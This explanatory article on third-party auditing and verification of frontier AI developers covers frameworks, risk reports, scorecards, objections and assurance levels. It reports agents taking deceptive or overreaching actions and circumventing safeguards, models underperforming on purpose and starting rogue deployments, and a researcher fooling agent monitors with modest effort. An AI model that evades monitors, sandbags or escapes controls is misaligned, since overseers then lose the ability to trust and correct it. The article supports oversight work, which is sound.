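# Third-party verification of AI risks and the open identification and mitigation of harms

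## What third-party verification of AI means

Third-party verification of AI means that someone independent checks what an AI developer claims about its own systems. Most of these claims concern danger, such as that a model lacks some harmful ability or that a safeguard works. Developers make such claims with every major release, based largely on tests they ran themselves, and much of the evidence stays inside the company. The open identification and mitigation of harms is a companion practice in which someone who encounters a fault reports it, whether or not the developer ever made a claim about it. The developer is then expected to fix the fault and tell others.

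### First, second and third parties

A used car can get three kinds of check before it is sold. If the seller inspects it and reports that the brakes are fine, that is a first-party check. If the buyer brings a mechanic, that is a second-party check, because the mechanic works for someone who wants the car. If both send it to an inspection station that neither owns the car nor wants it, that is a third-party check. The distinction depends on the checker's interest in the sale more than on skill. The seller probably knows the car best, but also has the most to gain from a good report.

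ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks on products and services of every kind, draws the same distinctions. It defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product or service as a user. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls is first-party. Regulators are second-party because they act on behalf of users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) departs from this usage by citing tests by British and American government institutes as examples of third-party assessment.

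Writers on AI also disagree about whether an auditor with a contract can be a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent party engaged specifically to carry out the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a contractor working for the developer as second-party and reserves the third-party label for organizations that have no contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) counts any auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The same firm could therefore be called third-party, second-party or internal, depending on the paper.

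A third party is a person or body that neither built the AI system nor buys or deploys it, and has no stake in the result of the check. For judging AI risk, whether outsiders have a stake in the result seems a better test than the agreements they have signed. An outsider who signs a confidentiality agreement to see a model's internals can still be a third party, though one whose income depends on pleasing the developer is much less likely to qualify.

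### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how well it answers questions about virology or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training, which a checker could confirm from records without testing the model. In an audit, which is broader than either, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, and reaches a reasoned conclusion about whether the claims hold or the organization meets a standard.

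Measuring a car's stopping distance is an evaluation. Checking the seller's statement that a garage replaced the brake pads in March is verification. Inspecting the whole car against a published roadworthiness standard, then issuing or refusing a certificate, is an audit.

The differences matter because even a careful evaluation can verify nothing if nobody decided beforehand what score would count against the claim. A company that claims only to have "thought about safety" will also pass verification easily, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure developers against outside standards as well as the developers' own claims.

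Much published work described as auditing falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that these audits look more like evaluations.

### What a frontier developer publishes

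A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies make their safety claims mainly in three kinds of document, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes all three kinds.

A safety framework sets out which risks a developer monitors and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Its thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. Anyone checking the company's conduct therefore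 has to know which column a sentence comes from. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind also served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, Anthropic reported that its own staff and outsiders had tried to break the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

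A risk report is a written argument that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the company's first under its current policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only employees use, and considers the safeguards together with the models' abilities. The policy calls for a new report every three to six months.

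### One claim taken apart

These documents contain claims such as "this model does not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon." *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. The claim about the novice barely meets this definition as worded.

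Whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon depends on how those terms are defined. Anthropic sets its threshold at people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and its wording covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as creating one. The answer also depends on the baseline, since a model might help a great deal compared with a library and hardly at all compared with other AI models already on the market. Anthropic writes "significantly" rather than "meaningfully", but neither word has a number attached, so two honest checkers could look at the same result and disagree.

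"This model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the bare model or the protected product that customers use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It therefore added protections, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The company's case has since relied heavily on these protections. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

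A checker would thus have two bodies of evidence to examine. One concerns what the model can do, and its weakness is that the tests may not resemble the real task. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely on inadequate benchmarks and on the assumption that weapons work takes tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that is hard to put into words. As a counterexample to that assumption, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case doesn't establish what a novice could do with a virus, but if they are right about the assumption, an accurate test score can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

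The other body of evidence concerns the protections: whether attackers can word prompts to get past the classifiers, whether thieves could copy the model, and whether the classifiers are running at all. Even the last of these needs checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging.

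Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It still changed its rating for February from very low to low, and acknowledged that similar problems it does not know about are more likely. Neither a test of the model nor a test of the classifier would have exposed the gap. A checker would have had to ask for a list of every way people reach the model, then find out whether the classifier ran on each.

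ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about a future use. In AI, "verification" usually covers both. A verifier can check records to see whether the classifier ran last month, but must partly forecast whether a novice will get meaningful help next month, however much access the verifier has.

### From claim to repair

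Checking a claim of this kind takes six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The developer makes a claim definite enough to be wrong.
2. The checker gets access to the evidence, which may mean the model, its logs, internal documents or the staff.
3. The checker runs tests, or examines the tests that the developer ran.
4. The checker reaches a conclusion, with some statement of how much confidence it deserves.
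5. The checker or the developer discloses the conclusion to people who have to rely on it.
6. The developer repairs what the check found, or withdraws the claim.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has mostly completed a few such checks. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside the report. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

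In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It issued an original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and said it would publish again if anything in the revision materially affected its opinions. Repairing a model or a safeguard is a larger undertaking than revising a report, and a reviewer of documents may have no way to confirm the repair.

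An outside body can also write the risk assessment itself. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR added a statement on redactions so that readers could tell whether the companies had held back anything important to METR's conclusions.

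### Open reporting

Many faults are not covered by any claim about the system, and these tend to surface because somebody notices them. A flaw usually means a reproducible condition in an AI system that can cause harm or that violates the developer's stated policy, while an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to it. A flaw may exist for months before it leads to an incident, and it may never lead to one.

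Another example comes from Anthropic's contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use the models directly. They had used models outside their assigned work. The models within reach included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which ran there for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The tipster needed no contract or agreed scope, but tips depend on luck, and a month without any may only mean that nobody looked.

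Software security has long had customs for handling such reports, including coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. AI had few such customs when researchers and security specialists met at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester (someone whom companies authorize to break into their systems), said his own procedure for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and posting it online. He added that when a flaw affects a model many companies build on, it is unclear whom to tell. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence saw a deeper difficulty in the probabilistic behavior of AI systems, which makes it hard for finders to pin down the harm or its mechanism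 and for developers to fix it. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, was less inclined to treat AI as a special case. She said about half of the AI vulnerabilities she had seen would disappear if developers followed secure software practices.

### History

The earliest outside checks examined systems already in use. *Outsider Oversight* acknowledges that journalists, academics and non-profits played critical roles in exposing the weaknesses of these systems, although such work is not conventionally considered auditing.

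In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, set much of the field's present agenda. More than 80 organizations had by then published principles for ethical AI, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. The group observed that people who board an aeroplane trust its manufacturer because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, not because of its publicity.

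The group made ten recommendations. Some were technical, such as keeping audit trails for safety-critical systems and measuring in detail the computing power that a single project uses. The institutional ones already included both routes. The group proposed a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also proposed bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws, and more sharing of incidents. It left open whether the auditing should be done by an independent body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, government agencies, private experts, or the company's own auditors with some of the results made public. It also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified and that somebody would have to bear the cost.

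In 2023, developers began voluntarily opening models to outside testing before release. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. By 2026, attention had moved towards required audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer's premises and systems for a period. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American efforts, which by September included state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

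## Why developers' own assessments are not enough

There is a case for outside checks even when a developer tests its own model honestly. Like the seller of a used car, the developer knows the product best and has the most to gain from a good report, so the public may have little reason to rely on its results.

### The argument

The people who build a model know which tests they ran and which they abandoned, how hard they tried to draw out a dangerous ability, and what the disappointing results were. Outsiders usually see only a table of scores. Brundage and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, whether the result generalizes, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

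The developer also gains from release. Delay costs it revenue and gives rivals time to catch up, while much of the harm from a bad release would be an externality, falling on people who never bought the product. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be customers. Lawsuits and lost reputation would shift some of the cost back to the developer, but its losses can't exceed its assets. So when a test result is ambiguous, the developer, which decides whether to test for another month, has a financial incentive not to.

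When buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, developers have less reason to test their models carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers would pay an extra $10 million for a model they knew had been tested carefully, that such testing costs $4 million, and that half of all developers do it. Buyers who cannot tell which half will pay about $5 million extra to any developer that claims to be careful. A careful developer then gains $1 million after testing costs, while a careless one that makes the same claim keeps the full $5 million. As more developers skip the tests, the premium shrinks, and once fewer than 40% are careful, careful testing loses money. A reliable check reverses the incentive, because the careful developer now gains $6 million and the careless one earns no premium.

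Even perfectly informed buyers would pay for too little protection against an epidemic, because they pay for their own safety and not for that of strangers. A third-party check doesn't correct this externality. Governments would have to supply the rest of the protection through liability or regulation, but they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one any better than buyers can.

Making developers publish everything would be a poor remedy, because some details are rightly secret and others need expert reading. A full description of how a classifier recognizes dangerous questions about pathogens, for example, would help an attacker get past it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to create a weapon or only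 a grasp of general microbiology. Most people could read every question without being able to tell which. Companies already show financial auditors and penetration testers material that they would never publish, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI.

### What developers promise

If this argument is right, we should expect developers left to themselves to make promises that outsiders find hard to check. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, a SaferAI study first published in December 2025. It covers the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

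The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the matter and 100% if it met the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

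Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Low scores were likely because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests the companies could promise much more than they do.

On outside audits, the companies differed widely:

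| Company | Overall score | Score for external audit | Commitment in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | Independent penetration tests and adversarial testing with outsiders |
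| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 16–21% | 10% | No concrete commitment to an audit |

SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which the researchers disclose.

All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This weakens even the better promises in the table, since a company that can block a report can choose which findings the public reads. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both left that check to their own discretion. An outside checker would also have had little to measure against, because no company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for those safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

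Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with good internal practices but thin paperwork would score lower than one that made good promises and followed through poorly. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. The researchers write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. Scorecards can also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The difference comes partly from what each scorecard counts, but a buyer who wants to know which company is more careful gets no clear answer.

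The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. For the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

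One would expect developers to weaken their safety commitments if care is expensive and rivals need not match it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company might lower its own requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. This reasoning is defensible for one company, but if every company adopts it, standards can fall to those of the least careful. Anthropic later retreated from unilateral pauses, though it explained why at length in public. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards between February and August 2025 and gave no clear justification.

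### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies tell the public about their models, rather than what they promise to do. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data and whether it names the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team gathered public information on the other six.

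The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but these shifts are only limited evidence of a change in transparency, because only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, several became stricter, and the group of companies was different. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated this as the current edition in October, also advises reading the fall with care. Some of the fall was real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

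Companies disclosed more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but none did so in a form that others could reproduce. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen.

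Wan and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives, because good results on ability help to sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits. They also found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that served both businesses and consumers. They reason that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks, so it looks for assurances before choosing one. Four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Still, the pattern fits the argument that companies disclose more when customers have a use for the information, and people who might be harmed without being customers don't have that leverage.

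IBM's score also shows that market pressure does not force companies into secrecy, since IBM discloses nearly everything on the list and remains in business. However, IBM doesn't compete at the frontier the way OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Objections

Most objections to outside checks in the current debate concern who should do the checking, what standard they should apply and what access they should have. Few opponents argue that developers should remain the only judges of their own systems, which they would have to show to make a case against outside checks.

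A developer's own teams have deep knowledge of its systems, which is why the Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. But the developer still has an interest in a good result and can still make mistakes, as Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic showed. According to the Forum, outsiders can repeat a test and find errors in how the developer ran or scored it, apply their own methods, or bring expertise that the company lacks.

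The Forum and the advocates of auditing disagree mainly about control. In the Forum's account, developers decide when outside assessors would be useful and how deeply to involve them. The Forum has practical reasons for caution, since repeating a full set of evaluations takes a lot of time and computing power and few organizations are qualified to do it. Those are reasons to choose carefully what outsiders test, but not to let the developer choose alone, since the test it would rather avoid may be the one that matters. The Forum's objection therefore affects how developers and assessors should divide the work, but doesn't undermine the case for outside assessment.

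TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a different problem with an Illinois bill for annual third-party audits of the largest developers. WTOP reported that its representative, Ninia Linero, told a legislative committee on May 20, 2026 that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which has since become law.

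TechNet has a point about the lack of standards. The Frontier Model Forum also says this makes results from different assessors hard to compare, and Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could score the same passage differently. But developers' own judgments are equally subjective, and developers make them in private with money at stake. Much of the subjectivity comes from the companies' own wording, such as "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk, which they could replace with numbers. An auditor can also publish the reasons for a judgment so that others can dispute it, as Stelling and colleagues did for all 780 of their scores.

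Narrowing the auditor's task makes the audit less subjective, but the audit can then miss risks. Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, which is a more definite question than whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could do everything its framework required and still release something risky. TechNet's objection thus concerns the design of an audit, and legislators can't fully satisfy it without making the audit less informative.

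Security is a more serious worry. Every outsider who sees a model's internals or the details of its safeguards could leak them, and a stolen model could do more damage than the audit prevented. Some checks of the most sensitive material may therefore not be worth the risk, but this does not rule out outside checking in general. Much of what an auditor needs, such as test records and staff interviews, does not include the model, and Brundage and colleagues propose showing certain information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises. Companies can also overstate the need for secrecy. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed their measures against model theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all.

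The most serious objection to auditing is that a weak audit gives false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behavior.

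A bad audit can be worse than none. In the invented example above, buyers paid a premium of only $5 million because they knew they could not tell careful developers from careless ones. If a lax auditor passes everyone and buyers trust the certificate, a careless developer collects the full $10 million. Careful testing still earns nothing extra, and buyers lose the suspicion that partly protected them. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lax.

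This objection is about how outside checks are designed, but the value of those checks depends on meeting it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the scope and assurance level of each audit, and that a separate body be set up with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A buyer could then see, for example, that an auditor had checked only whether a company followed its own procedures, and would have no reason to pay for more assurance than the audit provided.

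## What an audit examines and how much confidence it can give

An auditor has to decide what to examine and how much to accept without checking. Both choices limit what a good result means, and a reader who sees only "passed" can't tell what they were.

### Model, system and company

An audit can examine a model, the system built around it, or the whole company. The model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus whatever the developer adds, such as standing instructions, classifiers, monitoring, and tools the model can use. The company runs many such systems, controls the computers they run on, and employs the people who decide what to release.

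Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus on the company, because an auditor can assess one part of it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. They call this an abstraction error.

An audit of a model alone can't establish whether a system built on it is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when software connects it to tools and lets it work through a long series of steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities can pose little risk under strong controls. Two products can also run the same model and behave differently because one has web access or a looser filter. An auditor who tests a staging copy therefore learns only about that copy until somebody confirms that customers get the same configuration.

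A clean result on one system does not apply to the whole company. Developers also keep research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, although the biological classifiers were not running there. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report refers to two internal models. One was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so an audit of only the released models would have missed the company's strongest model.

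A company may secure its public interface well but its stored model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems with evidence about computing hardware and governance. Hardware records matter because a large training run uses many chips, so chips the company can't account for may have been used to train a model the auditor hasn't heard about. Governance matters partly because it helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a safety document deserves less trust if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

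Some questions make sense only at company level. In a pilot at four leading developers, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR looked for means, motive and opportunity, and opportunity depends on a company's security and monitoring as well as on its models. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

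*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says the company-level audit that Brundage and colleagues propose has the broadest scope in the existing literature, but points out that nobody has proposed auditing what the people involved understand. As AI systems do more of the research, employees could follow every approval procedure correctly without understanding what they approve.

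### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues limit their proposed audits to harms that they can link to something a company did or failed to do. They sort these into four categories and compare them with what company policies and the main American and European rules already cover:

| Risk | Examples | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
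| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behavior | An agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of model weights or customer data, sabotage of a model | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social harms | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, encouragement of self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

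Loss of control over an AI system counts as unintended behavior because no human intended it, even if the system pursues a goal coherently. Other classifications give it its own category.

To check their four categories, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The categories covered all of them except cases that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, and cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This is reasonable evidence that the categories fit the harms people already report, but weaker evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, which are a large part of the reason for auditing frontier developers.

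By design, the list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, or the economy becoming more vulnerable to power cuts. These may be serious, but no single company causes them, so the public would learn nothing about them from a clean audit.

### The four assurance levels

A high AI Assurance Level does not mean a good result, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. At the two lower levels auditors mainly look for mistakes and carelessness, and at the two higher levels they also try to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues gave these estimates in January 2026, and stressed that the costs were very uncertain:

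| Level | Length | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with some investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

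They recommend that every frontier developer start with AAL-1, and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2.

Suppose a developer claims that no model used inside the company has bypassed its safeguards. To make the claim specific enough to check, we can limit it to agents that employees ran from January to June, and define a bypass as any action that a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), a permission rule or a monitor should have stopped. An auditor should start out suspicious, because METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and its examples of overreach include circumventing safeguards.

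At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system over a few weeks. Access is black-box, which here means the auditor can send inputs to several versions of the model, with the classifiers on or off, and read the outputs, including the model's written reasoning. The company also supplies an organization chart and signed statements, and makes a few key employees available for interview. The auditor could give the agent difficult tasks in a sandbox with a known hole and see whether it escapes. For what happened between January and June, the auditor would rely almost entirely on management's word. The conclusion might read: "In three weeks of tests this version bypassed nothing, and management reports no earlier cases." If managers hid an incident or never heard of it, the auditor would probably not find out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an engagement would not count as an audit under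 the standards of some other fields.

An AAL-2 auditor has months to work and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The auditor has grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's internals, and can remove every safeguard to see what the model does without them. The company provides samples of its logs, records of how it allocated computing power, its safety documents and information on past incidents. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and checks statistically that the audited model is the one in use.

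For the claim about bypasses, the auditor could now read a sample of agent sessions, compare it with the company's incident list, and ask engineers whether anything is missing. This might reveal a bypass that a team fixed and never recorded. But the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If one session in 10,000 contained a bypass, a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain no bypasses about 82% of the time. The sample would also exclude any sessions from a model that the company never disclosed.

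At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to the internals of every model, and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated tools watch deployments continuously, and the auditor matches the use of computing power to declared projects so that a large undisclosed training run would show up. The auditor could look for bypasses across all internal deployments as they happened, rather than sampling sessions. This level of assurance still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Sophisticated deception could go undetected if it compromised the monitoring or if several parties colluded.

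That gap is important for this claim. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, playing a misbehaving model. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors. A more capable model that succeeded could remove the evidence an AAL-3 auditor relies on, even if everyone at the company were honest.

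At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company may exploit any opportunity to cheat. The company's logs would reveal any tampering, and its chips would supply cryptographic proof of what they had run. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites without notice, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. For the claim about bypasses, the auditor could now rule out that staff or a model had secretly edited the record. Some deception could still succeed through an unforeseen evasion technique or an unknown weakness in the cryptography. Someone would also have to recognize a bypass in the record, which may be difficult if the agent's action looked like ordinary work.

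So far, outside assessments do not fit the AAL scale neatly. METR's pilot covered four companies and asked a company-level question, which is broader than AAL-1 requires, but its assessment window lasted only a month and the companies supplied much of the information. Any of them could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information. A broader assessment therefore does not necessarily give more certainty. Because a single AAL number combines breadth and certainty, an audit report has to state its scope separately.

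METR's later assessment at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 in length and depth. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and used internal data and interviews, but addressed only how much AI is speeding up AI research. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR says that it could publish its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence, so readers who can't see the evidence also have to decide how far to trust the auditor.

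### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its AI is safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

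The reviewer first has to turn the framework's promises into things that somebody can check. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation, or break each promise down into controls. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls might require the company to review the threats every quarter, hold a meeting after each new release, and name two employees to monitor the safety case. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and records whether the company has put each one into practice.

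How much confidence a positive finding deserves depends on the available evidence. Organization charts and board minutes show what the company intended, while internal reports and approval emails show that a process exists. To find out whether employees follow it, the reviewer has to interview them and watch them work. Technical records such as system logs can confirm or contradict their accounts. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. Employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or would lose money if a launch were delayed, so private interviews and whistleblower protection affect the quality of the result.

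A compliance review can hold a company only to what its framework requires. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with conditions under which a company must consult experts, and asking reviewers to list promises too vague to check.

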